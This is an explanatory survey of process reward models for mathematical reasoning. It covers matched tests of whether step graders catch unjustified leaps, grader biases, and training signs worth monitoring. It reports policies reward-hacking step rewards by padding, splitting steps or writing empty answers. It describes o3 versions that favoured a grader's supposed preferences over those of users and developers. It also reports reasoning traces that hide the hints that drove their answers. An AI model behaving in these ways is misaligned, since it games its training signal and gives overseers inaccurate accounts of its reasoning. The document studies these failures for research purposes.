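| Small and valid | 7¹⁰ leaves remainder 1. | 7¹⁰⁰ = (7¹⁰)¹⁰, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1. |
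| Large and valid | 7³ leaves remainder 2. | 7¹⁰⁰ = (7¹⁰)¹⁰, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1. |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 7³ leaves remainder 2. | 100 leaves remainder 1, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1. |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 7³ leaves remainder 2. | 100 leaves remainder 1, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 7. |

The small and large versions of the step are identical. Only the earlier line changes, so a grader can't tell them apart by the step's truth, length, wording or tone. In the large version, the reader has to work out that 7¹⁰ leaves remainder 1, which takes several lines.

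The third version assumes that a power leaves the same remainder as its exponent, which is false even for 7¹. As with cancelling the sixes in 16/64, "invalid" here means that the rule fails for other numbers.

To run the test:

1. Decide who the reader is, which results the trace may use and how much effort the reader should need. For a prompted grader, put this in the prompt. In the example, the reader knows that remainders multiply and shouldn't need pencil and paper.
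2. Write at least 100 sets of four on varied topics. Worked solutions are a good source: find a step that depends on one earlier line, and replace that line with a true but unhelpful one of about the same length.
3. Have two people judge the steps without knowing which version is which, and drop any set where they don't both pass the small version and fail the large one.
4. Show the grader each version separately, so that it can't compare them.
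5. Count how often it scores the small version above the large one from the same set, with a tie counting as half.

A result of 50% means the grader doesn't separate small inferences from leaps at all. With 100 sets, luck alone can easily move the result by up to 10 points, so anything below about 60% is weak evidence.

A grader can fail this test and still look accurate on an ordinary mix of steps. The numbers in the next table are invented.

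| Version | Steps | Correct verdict | Grader passes | Correct verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and valid | 700 | Pass | 97% | 679 |
| Large and valid | 50 | Fail | 96% | 2 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 50 | Fail | 60% | 20 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 200 | Fail | 8% | 184 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 885 |

This grader is right 88.5% of the time, but it passes 96% of leaps, almost the same as the 97% of small steps it passes. Leaps make up only a twentieth of the steps, so getting nearly all of them wrong lowers its accuracy by less than five points. Balancing good and bad steps doesn't expose the problem either. The grader passes 97% of the good steps and catches 206 of the 300 bad ones (68.7%), for an F1 of about 80. It also passes invalid steps far more often when their conclusions are true, which suggests that it mostly checks conclusions.

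### Shortcuts a grader may use

The most obvious shortcut for a step grader is to judge whether a step's conclusion is true instead of whether it is justified. The PRM in the Qwen team's comparison that missed nearly all the errors in solutions with right answers may have taken this shortcut, though that comparison wasn't a controlled test. Comparing the two invalid versions in the matched test would isolate the shortcut's effect.

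Familiar wording may also help a step pass. Pandit and colleagues had models grade their own solutions and each other's. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it caught errors least often in its own work. GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be harder to see. A cleaner test would be to have another model paraphrase each step, then check whether the grader's scores change.

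None of the four benchmarks varies length independently, and on some of them a grader would score higher if it were biased against long traces. In the hardest part of *ProcessBench*, flawed solutions average 8.6 steps and flawless ones 7.4. For physics in LSR-Ben, the averages are 14.3 and 11.1.

Song and colleagues found that two PRMs, Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, caught more errors later in a solution, while the leading proprietary models did about equally well throughout. A late error has more preceding text to contradict, so this isn't necessarily a bias.

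A confident tone didn't make false statements harder to catch on PRMBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught 64.1% of the confident ones and 50.6% of the plain ones, and GPT-4o did about equally well on both. But GPT-4o wrote different false statements for the two categories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Adding "clearly" to otherwise identical steps would be a better test, especially for leaps, where writers often use the word in place of the missing argument.

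### Passing steps by default

A grader can also pass any step that isn't obviously wrong. Agrawal and colleagues call this *overcredit*. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 69.3% of the bad steps and failed only 4.3% of the good ones. They trace the problem partly to unbalanced labels. Most of the solutions in PRM800K are flawed, but 73.1% of the steps are labelled correct because a flawed solution usually begins with several good steps.

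Not every grader has this bias. GenPRM-7B, which they also list, catches 73.9% of bad steps but passes only 52.3% of good ones. Unbalanced labels seem to explain less of the bias than one might expect. When they gave the Qwen PRM further training on matched good and bad steps, with the usual penalty for each step, it still passed 67.3% of the bad ones. Training it to compare the steps in each pair lowered this to 61.8%.

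Their method, PRISM, builds on this comparison. It shows the PRM two possible next steps after the same prefix and applies the penalty

−log σ(r_good − r_bad),

where the two r's are the PRM's scores and σ is the function used earlier to map numbers to the range between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the good step's score rises above the bad one's.

Some of the bad steps come from PRM800K. For the rest, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and labels it as a bad next step because it comes too early. For example, the step might give the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying it. The root may be correct, but the trace hasn't derived it yet, so these labels train the PRM to penalize leaps to true conclusions.

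After this training, the PRM passed 47.1% of PRMBench's bad steps instead of 69.3%, but failed 12.7% of the good ones instead of 4.3%. The table gives its PRMBench scores by category. The middle column shows its scores after training only on pairs from PRM800K, without the steps that come too early.

| Category | Before | PRM800K pairs | Full PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular logic | 55.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
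| Missing prerequisite | 57.7 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Plain false statement | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Confident false statement | 78.5 | 75.0 | 75.6 |

The two categories closest to leaps improved most, but most of that improvement came from comparing ordinary pairs. Adding the early steps raised the score for missing prerequisites by only half a point. On *ProcessBench*, PRISM found more first errors but also wrongly flagged errors in more flawless solutions, so its F1 stayed about the same.

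The labels for early steps also rely on a doubtful assumption, that a step from later in one solution would be wrong if it came sooner. In the full calculation of 13⁵ + 16⁵, one can work out either power first. But if the original solution starts with 13⁵, PRISM can label "16⁵ = 1,048,576" as a bad first step, even though it doesn't depend on any missing step. A PRM trained on these labels might learn to check whether each step is supported, or it might only learn the usual order of steps. One could test this by adding small valid steps in an unusual order to the matched test and seeing whether the PRM still accepts them.

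## Using step scores as a reward in training

A step grader that passes leaps does limited harm when people use it only to check finished traces. If its scores become rewards, it also shapes the traces, because training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well. The model in training is known as the *policy*. A typical round of reinforcement learning with a process reward model (PRM) goes like this:

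1. The policy writes several traces for one question, often eight.
2. The PRM scores every step.
3. A formula turns the scores into a *return* for each step, which measures how well the trace did from that step on.
4. The training program compares these returns with those of the other traces. It makes steps with above-average returns more likely and the rest less likely.

The PRM usually stays the same while the policy changes over hundreds of rounds. Even a small error in the PRM can therefore matter a great deal if the error always raises the scores of the same kind of text.

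### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

There are several ways to combine step scores r_1 to r_n into one reward for the trace:

- Sum: r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n
- Mean: the sum divided by n
- Product: r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n
- Minimum: the lowest of the scores

Suppose the question is again what remainder 7¹⁰⁰ leaves when divided by 11, and the policy writes:

1. 7² = 49, which leaves remainder 5.
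2. So 7³ leaves the same remainder as 5 × 7 = 35, which is 2.
3. 7¹⁰⁰ = (7¹⁰)¹⁰.
4. So 7¹⁰⁰ leaves remainder 1.
5. The answer is 1.

Step 4 is a leap, because no earlier step gives the remainder of 7¹⁰. Two more lines would fill the gap: 7⁵ = 7² × 7³ leaves remainder 5 × 2 = 10, so 7¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 10² = 100, which is 1.

The next table compares this trace with some alternatives, using invented scores. Good steps get 0.9, and the leap gets 0.2 if the PRM detects the gap and 0.9 if it doesn't.

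| Trace | Steps | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap, noticed | 5 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Leap, noticed, plus five true but useless lines | 10 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Leap, not noticed | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Gap filled | 7 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| One safe opening line (scored 0.95) and nothing else | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing gives the highest reward to the padded leap. Taking the product or the minimum sharply lowers the leap's reward, but only if the PRM gives the leap a low score. If it doesn't, the product is higher for the leap than for the full argument, because every extra line lowers it. Every rule except the sum gives the highest reward to the trace that contains no attempt to answer the question.

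The rule also determines which steps get the credit. In standard reinforcement learning, the return of step t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace this with the minimum of r_t to r_n for every step up to and including the worst one, and with 0 for the steps after it. Their PRM can give bad steps negative scores, so let a good step in the example score 0.8 and the leap −0.6. With γ = 1, summing gives the five steps returns of 2.6, 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8. Even the leap has a positive return, because the good line after it outweighs it. The minimum rule gives the first four steps −0.6 and the last step 0. That is hard on the three good steps before the leap, but an outcome reward treats the early steps of a failed trace the same way.

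One of Cheng and colleagues' training examples was a nine-line trace about rotating a complex number. Summing the step scores gave returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 to the three opening lines, which only planned the solution, and negative returns to all six lines of the solution itself. They observed that a policy trained this way learns to plan without solving anything.

The product also has a step-by-step version. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h_t, the probability that a trace goes wrong at step t if it was fine before. The reward for the step is

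r_t = log(1 − h_t),

and these rewards add up to the logarithm of the product. In the example, each good step earns about −0.11 and the leap −1.61. No step can earn more than 0, so padding never pays. But here a trace has "gone wrong" only when it can no longer reach the right answer. A leap to a true conclusion doesn't count, so a model that estimated h_t perfectly would not penalise it.

### Rewarding progress

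Another idea is to reward a step for how much it improves the policy's chance of success. *Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur and colleagues (2024), is the best-known version. As *StepWiser* presents it, the reward for step t is

Q_t + α (Q*_t − Q*_{t−1}).

Q_t is the chance that the policy reaches the right answer after step t, which can be estimated from sampled continuations. Q*_t is the chance that at least one of n attempts would succeed, or 1 − (1 − Q_t)ⁿ, and α sets the weight given to progress. With n = 4, a step that raises Q from 0.1 to 0.3 raises Q* by about 0.42, while one that raises Q from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it by less than 0.01. The formula therefore gives most credit for progress on problems that the policy usually fails.

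Progress is useful to measure, but it differs from justification. Suppose the policy's chance of correctly answering the question about 7¹⁰⁰ is 0.3 at the start, 0.3 after each of the first two steps, 0.4 after the third, and 1 once the fourth states that the remainder is 1. The progress made by the five steps is then 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the fourth step gets most of the credit even though it leaps to its result. Filling that gap would spread the 0.6 over three lines without increasing it, because total progress is always the final chance minus the initial one. This makes pure progress rewards resistant to padding, but it also means that their total can't favour a trace that justifies its conclusion over one that reaches the same conclusion without justifying it.

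Justified steps can also make negative progress. A policy might sensibly try factoring, work correctly for ten lines and find that the approach leads nowhere. Every step was justified, but the attempt may have used up space that the policy needed for a better method.

### How a policy exploits a step grader

*Reward hacking* means getting a higher reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. It doesn't require intention, because each round of training makes phrasings that score even slightly higher slightly more common.

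When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the simplest way to inflate it is to add unnecessary steps. Restating the question can earn 0.9, and so can each of three checks of the same calculation. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with an ordinary process reward model (PRM). The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became very long and repetitive.

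A policy can also change where its steps begin and end, since most graders split traces at line breaks, which the policy generates. If the reward is the sum of step scores, splitting a calculation that scores 0.9 into three lines that each score 0.9 raises the reward to 2.7. If the reward is the product, merging three such lines into one step that scores 0.9 raises it from 0.73 to 0.9. Merging may also hide an unjustified inference in the middle of a long paragraph.

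A policy might also exploit confident wording. On PRMBench, a confident tone didn't make false statements harder to catch, but the benchmark's errors were written in advance. Training is a much harder test because the policy tries a huge number of phrasings and training reinforces those that score well. If adding "clearly" raised the average score of a step that skips reasoning from 0.5 to 0.6, the policy would probably learn to add the word long before it learned to supply the missing reasoning.

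Gadetsky and colleagues give the most detailed record of reward hacking. They compared their unsupervised PRM with a similar PRM trained on human labels, using Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule to train three policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each setting three times. With the human-labelled PRM, all three policies eventually wrote empty or nearly empty answers. Some answers were only blank lines, which earned a reward of about 0.65. One policy collapsed within 50 rounds, while the smallest lasted several hundred.

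The unsupervised PRM was more resistant to hacking. Two policies, both specialised in mathematics, completed training with no sign of it. After about 100 rounds, the third, a general model, began to write one correct opening step and then stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that the equation gives two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3. The PRM scored this 0.99. That score is reasonable because the step is true, relevant and justified, but the reward is flawed because it doesn't require an answer.

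To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third by the ordinary method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The empty answers disappeared, and the policy instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. They conclude that the form of the hacking depends mainly on the labels and not on how the PRM learned from them.

### Gains from step rewards

Step rewards can improve final answers if training doesn't collapse. Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K and used it to train three policies. When they used the minimum of the step rewards, training with the PRM alone matched training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps. When they summed the step rewards instead, training collapsed almost at once. Their best model also received answer-based rewards on a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3% on five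 mathematics benchmarks.

In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, the smallest policy averaged about 47% on three benchmarks after training with the unsupervised PRM, compared with 43% after training on final answers. This PRM locates errors less accurately than the leading supervised PRMs, so a PRM's score on error-location benchmarks is a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward.

A model trained with Zhang and colleagues' product-based reward scored 77.8% on a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 76.2% for one trained on final answers. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 43.3% and 30.0%, a difference of only four problems out of thirty.

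*StepWiser* used step scores to choose training data instead of as a direct reward. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each problem, then trained on the correct-answer solution whose steps the judge scored highest on average. Its average accuracy on two test sets rose from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when only the final answer determined the choice. Selecting data once gives the model little opportunity to exploit the judge, so this result doesn't show whether the judge would remain reliable as a reward over hundreds of rounds.

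All of these results measure how often the answer is right. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, also checked the traces. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They counted a trace as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. They tested accuracy on 1,319 problems and the other measures, including validity, on 45.

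| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Difference from reference length | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps | 77% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps | 84% |

Training with the process reward alone produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid traces. (The abstract contradicts these figures, describing the process-only traces as having higher step validity and lengths closer to the reference.) The traces were long and often contradicted themselves, as one would expect if the policy was rewarded for individual calculations without having to connect them. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed most of these problems.

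However, each row comes from a single training run, and the gap between 22% and 40% could be chance, since it is only 10 versus 18 of 45 traces. Oddly, the model trained to match the reference steps also matched them least often. A mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome reward gave 49.3% right answers, fewer than outcome reward alone, which may be another sign of how much these runs vary. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy and validity can move in opposite directions, but weak evidence about which reward is best.

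### Reasons to drop step rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a widely copied reasoning model trained on mathematics and code mainly with outcome rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that its developers counted PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. The developers wrote in the R1 report that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct because labels from models may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. They added that a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process. They still thought PRMs were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

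In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) also failed to make step rewards work, even on tasks that seem ideal for them. One set of problems gives a chain of facts about restaurant prices and asks for the price of a dish. Half of the problems leave out a fact needed to work out the price, so the right answer is "Unknown". A model therefore has to recognise when its premises don't support a conclusion.

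When trained with outcome rewards, all three small models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the problems. When every trace for a question fails, all the traces get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Step rewards should help here, because some failed traces contain more good steps than others.

Liu and colleagues tried dividing traces by sentences, line breaks and explicit markers, and rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately or in weighted combinations. The step scores came from a model judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from the model's own uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful signal for any model on either of their two datasets. Adding a correct trace to each group for comparison did work. On the price problems, it raised a model with 1.7 billion parameters from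 50% to 99.3%, but it raised the largest model, with 3 billion, only from 50% to 65.7%.

They describe the failed attempts in an appendix without any figures, so we can't tell how close each one came to working or how carefully they tuned it. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. Still, if exact checks on intermediate values didn't help, noise in a learned PRM can't be the only problem.

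### Rewarding rigour in whole proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek used a learned grader as a reward with much more success. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs and a *verifier* to grade them. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step clearly justified
- 0.5 for a proof whose logic is sound overall but which has minor errors or omits details
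- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

A leap therefore reduces the reward by half or to zero, even if the leap's conclusion is true. Scoring the whole proof also removes some of the exploits above, because padding can't make up for a gap and a single correct opening line is not a complete proof.

Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score and s was the expert's. A verifier could therefore get full reward for correctly giving a flawed proof 0.5 while reporting errors that weren't there. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.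 The meta-verifier itself supplied those ratings, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. If its output is in the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score).

The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's own grade is to the verifier's and on the quality of its analysis. A proof that omits details earns 0.62 if the model accurately admits this, and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. Filling in the details and recognising that the proof is now complete earns 1, so the model benefits from admitting a gap and benefits more from repairing it.

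As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any problems it reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no problems, the proof got 1. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

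Using a lot of computation on each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts, rather than the verifier, graded these proofs. This is the best evidence here that a reward for justification can produce well-justified work. But the experiment didn't include an otherwise identical model trained without the verifier. It also used one score for each proof, so it doesn't show that scoring individual steps would work as well.

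### Whether outcome rewards improve the steps

Step rewards would matter less if rewarding right answers also improved the reasoning, but earlier work cast doubt on whether it does. A common measure, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if any of K traces reaches the right answer. Models without this training often caught up with trained ones when K was large, which suggested that training made right answers more frequent without teaching the model to solve new problems.

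Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that Pass@K gives credit for lucky guesses. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K traces has both a right answer and correct reasoning. They argue that outcome rewards do promote correct reasoning by this measure.

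To see why we might expect this, suppose half of a model's traces are well reasoned, and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. Then 75% of the right answers come from good reasoning, so rewarding right answers reinforces good reasoning more often than bad, even without step scores.

By the same argument, outcome rewards should reduce errors that make the answer wrong but do little about leaps. If a trace that leaps to a true conclusion is right as often as one that derives it, rewarding right answers won't favour either. Palandye and colleagues' figures are worse than this predicts, with outcome training lowering the share of valid traces from 56% to 40%, but they come from one small model and the difference is only seven traces.

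CoT-Pass@K also depends on who or what judges the reasoning, because a judge that misses leaps will count them as correct reasoning. The name does not always refer to the same measure. Palandye and colleagues report a "CoT-Pass@1" that checks only the final answer, so it equals ordinary accuracy.

### Learning what the grader wants

In the cases so far, the policy has exploited a grader by drifting towards text that scores well. A capable model might also form beliefs about what its grader prefers and act on them. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on invented documents in which its grader's preferences conflicted with those of its users or developers, then compared how the copies behaved on a later task. The more a model's behaviour follows the preferences that the documents attribute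 to the grader, the more reward-seeking it is.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. These versions often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, and later versions did so more. Models deliberately trained to hack rewards became much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences.

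The study suggests a risk for PRMs, though it isn't about step graders and doesn't show that PRMs have this effect. A model that believes its grader rewards short, tidy steps might write them whether or not they support its answer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on such beliefs without stating them, so searching traces for remarks about the grader is not enough. Their method could test the risk directly by teaching one copy of a model that the grader penalises leaps and another that the grader ignores them, then checking whether the second copy leaves more gaps.

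### What to monitor during training

The reward itself is a poor guide to progress, because it rises during both learning and hacking. It needs an independent comparison, such as accuracy on unseen problems and a regular sample of traces that people or a different grader check for gaps. Several other measurements are cheap:

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Reward rises while accuracy falls | The policy is exploiting the grader. |
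| Reward jumps and length drops sharply | The policy is writing empty answers or stopping after a safe opening. |
| Length and repetition both rise | The policy is padding. |
| Steps get shorter or longer while the total length stays the same | The policy is splitting or merging steps. |
| The output suddenly moves far from the original model's | The policy has found a new exploit. |

Zhang and colleagues measured repetition with a score from 0 to 1 based on how often short sequences of words recur. The usual measure of a trained model's distance from the original is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. In Gadetsky and colleagues' work, it jumped when the trained models began writing empty answers.

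It also helps to read the traces with the highest rewards, since exploits are concentrated there. This applies to outcome rewards too, as Cheng and colleagues found that long, repetitive traces that the answer checker had marked correct could make training collapse within five updates. Mixing some outcome rewards with the PRM's rewards doesn't remove the need for these checks. Cheng and colleagues found that mixing reduced hacking, but for one of Gadetsky and colleagues' policies, hacking started earlier with the mixture than with the PRM alone.

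None of these signs would reveal a policy that keeps its accuracy and length steady while its steps become better worded but less well supported. Detecting this takes two comparisons on good steps from the current policy. The first is the matched-step test, which replaces an earlier line that a step needs with an irrelevant one. The second has the PRM score the same steps in plain wording, without phrases such as "clearly". If the PRM rewards support, its score should fall sharply in the first comparison and barely change in the second. If the average score instead falls from 0.90 to only 0.88 without the needed line but to 0.70 with plain wording, the PRM is rewarding style. Both comparisons are worth repeating during training, because a PRM that passes on the first policy's traces may fail on those of a policy that has adapted to it for 300 rounds.

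## Checking whether the answer rests on the written steps

Even a process reward model (PRM) that rewards steps for being well supported, regardless of style, scores only the written argument. The model that wrote the argument may have reached its answer some other way. Similarly, a juror can hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty but vote to convict because she dislikes his accent, so her verdict doesn't rest on the good argument she has for it.

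Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons it is held for the *basing relation*. Good reasons give a belief *propositional* justification, whether or not the believer uses them. The belief has *doxastic* justification only if the believer holds it because of those reasons. Suppose a model writes that 13⁵ + 16⁵ and 17⁵ are different numbers because their last digits differ. If it had already reached that answer because the question looked like Fermat's Last Theorem, the written argument is just as good, but the answer doesn't rest on it.

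### What makes a step an inference

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) considers someone who believes that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet, and who infers that the streets are wet. A thought can follow another, or even be caused by it, without being inferred from it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, seeing Aline makes a man drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. Seeing Aline helped cause this belief, but he didn't infer it from seeing her.

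Even when one thought directly causes another, the thinker may not have inferred the second from the first. Boghossian imagines a depressed man whose thought "I am having fun" routinely leads straight to the thought "There is so much suffering in the world." This isn't an inference, because he doesn't treat the first thought as support for the second. Boghossian therefore proposes the *taking condition*: to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

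The condition explains why most people couldn't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, even if they were willing to be irrational. Without a proof, they can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious. Schechter's aliens would presumably meet the condition too, so a step that meets it is an inference but isn't necessarily justified.

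The difficulty is to say what "taking" consists of, and Boghossian himself finds problems with every candidate.

- A belief that the premises support the conclusion seems too sophisticated. A child playing hide-and-seek can work out where a friend is hiding without having the concept of a premise. A simpler belief, that the streets are wet if both premises are true, leads back to Carroll's tortoise if it counts as a further premise. If it only operates in the background, we need to know how a background belief differs from one that the conclusion rests on, which is what we were trying to explain.
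- A feeling that the conclusion follows needs no justification of its own, so it avoids some of these problems. But Boghossian thinks it leads to the same circle as seeing that modus ponens is valid.
- A readiness to cite the premises when asked comes too late. What people say afterwards may be very good evidence of their reasons, but it can't make something their reason, because a reason has to have helped cause the belief. The same is true of asking a model why it gave an answer.
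- Following a rule, such as modus ponens, fits the condition best. But applying a rule that one has in mind seems to require inferring what it demands in the present case, which starts a regress. A mere habit of acting in line with the rule leaves out the taking.

Boghossian leans towards the last option and accepts that nobody can analyse rule-following further. His condition is therefore hard to apply to a machine, because we have nothing to test for.

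*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes two less demanding accounts of inference. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, an inference can be a *bare inferential transition*, in which a rule built into the mind takes the thinker directly from one sentence-like state to another because of their form. The thinker needn't be aware of the rule, which may be a bad one and may often misfire. Cameron Buckner requires only a flexible judgment of similarity. Lions in one African game reserve have learned that giraffes, which are normally dangerous to attack, are safe prey when stuck in a sandy riverbed. On Buckner's account, a lioness who recognises a new case of this kind and attacks has made an inference.

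The table applies these accounts to a language model.

| Account | What the model would need |
|---|---|
| Taking as a belief | An internal state representing that the earlier lines support the answer, which helps produce the answer |
| Taking as a feeling | An internal signal that the answer follows, which pulls the model towards it |
| Taking as rule-following | To follow a rule and not merely behave in line with it |
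| Bare transitions | Sentence-like internal states, and a built-in rule that works on their form |
| Similarity judgments | A flexible way to classify a new case by its likeness to earlier ones |

Evidence about bare transitions is hard to interpret. Ozeki and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged inferences of the same form less accurately when their content conflicted with common sense. This is evidence against a rule that depends only on form, but it doesn't exclude one, because the account allows the rule to fail in some cases.

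### Whether language models infer or only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate, much as the thought of Paris brings up the thought of France. Their argument depends on how associations can be changed. Someone who vomited after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, may still feel sick at its smell even after learning that the real cause was poison. Reasons don't remove the association, so removing it takes either *extinction*, which means repeatedly smelling the dish without getting sick, or *counterconditioning*, which gives the smell an opposite value. If only these two methods can directly change a transition between thoughts, the transition is probably associative.

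They then consider four ways of changing what a model does:

- Further training on text works like extinction. If a model has learned to write "furiously" after "sleep", reading enough text in which other words follow will break the habit.
- Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because low scores give the unwanted output a negative value.
- Adjusting a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, doesn't target any particular transition.
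- Chatting can offer the model a reason, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Gottlieb and colleagues think that a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights. Nothing in a chat could then become a belief, and a thinker can't act for a reason that she doesn't believe.

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang are more sceptical and argue that language models don't think. On their view, anything that thinks is mostly rational, and a model wouldn't be, because its premises would be about patterns of words rather than the world. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference, so an irrational model would be thinking. Buckner's account is a problem for their own conclusion because it treats inference as a refined form of association. If he is right, a model that only associates might still infer.

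The weakest part of Gottlieb and colleagues' argument seems to be its treatment of chatting. A model reads its own trace the same way it reads a chat, without changing its weights, so their argument would imply that no line in a trace can be a model's reason for the next. But people often reason from something they have just noticed and will forget within a minute, and it is unclear why a model's reasons would have to last longer. They also admit that learning a rule from a prompt, such as y = 2x + 1 from three pairs of numbers, doesn't look much like association. The training method doesn't settle the matter either, since a pupil who learned long division only by having answers marked right or wrong may still be applying a rule.

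Graders can make progress without resolving this dispute, because all of these accounts require the premises to help produce the conclusion, and experiments can test whether they do. The example of the depressive shows that a causal link isn't enough for inference, but if a model's steps contributed nothing to its answer, the answer doesn't rest on them.

### Planting a hint

One kind of experiment plants a cause and checks whether the trace mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

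1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. If the answer switches to that option, assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One kind only reordered the options, so there was nothing in the text to acknowledge. The other five changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The acknowledgment rate barely varied with model size.

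The rates depended heavily on who or what judged the traces. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models. The table gives the percentage of hints acknowledged in the traces, as measured by each method.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
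| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap is largest for the professor hint. The phrase search passed any trace that mentioned the professor's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on it. A model could mention the professor, say it would work out the answer independently, and then adopt the professor's answer anyway. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the 39% in the earlier experiment. That difference may also reflect Young's more explicit hints, a different judging standard or an updated model.

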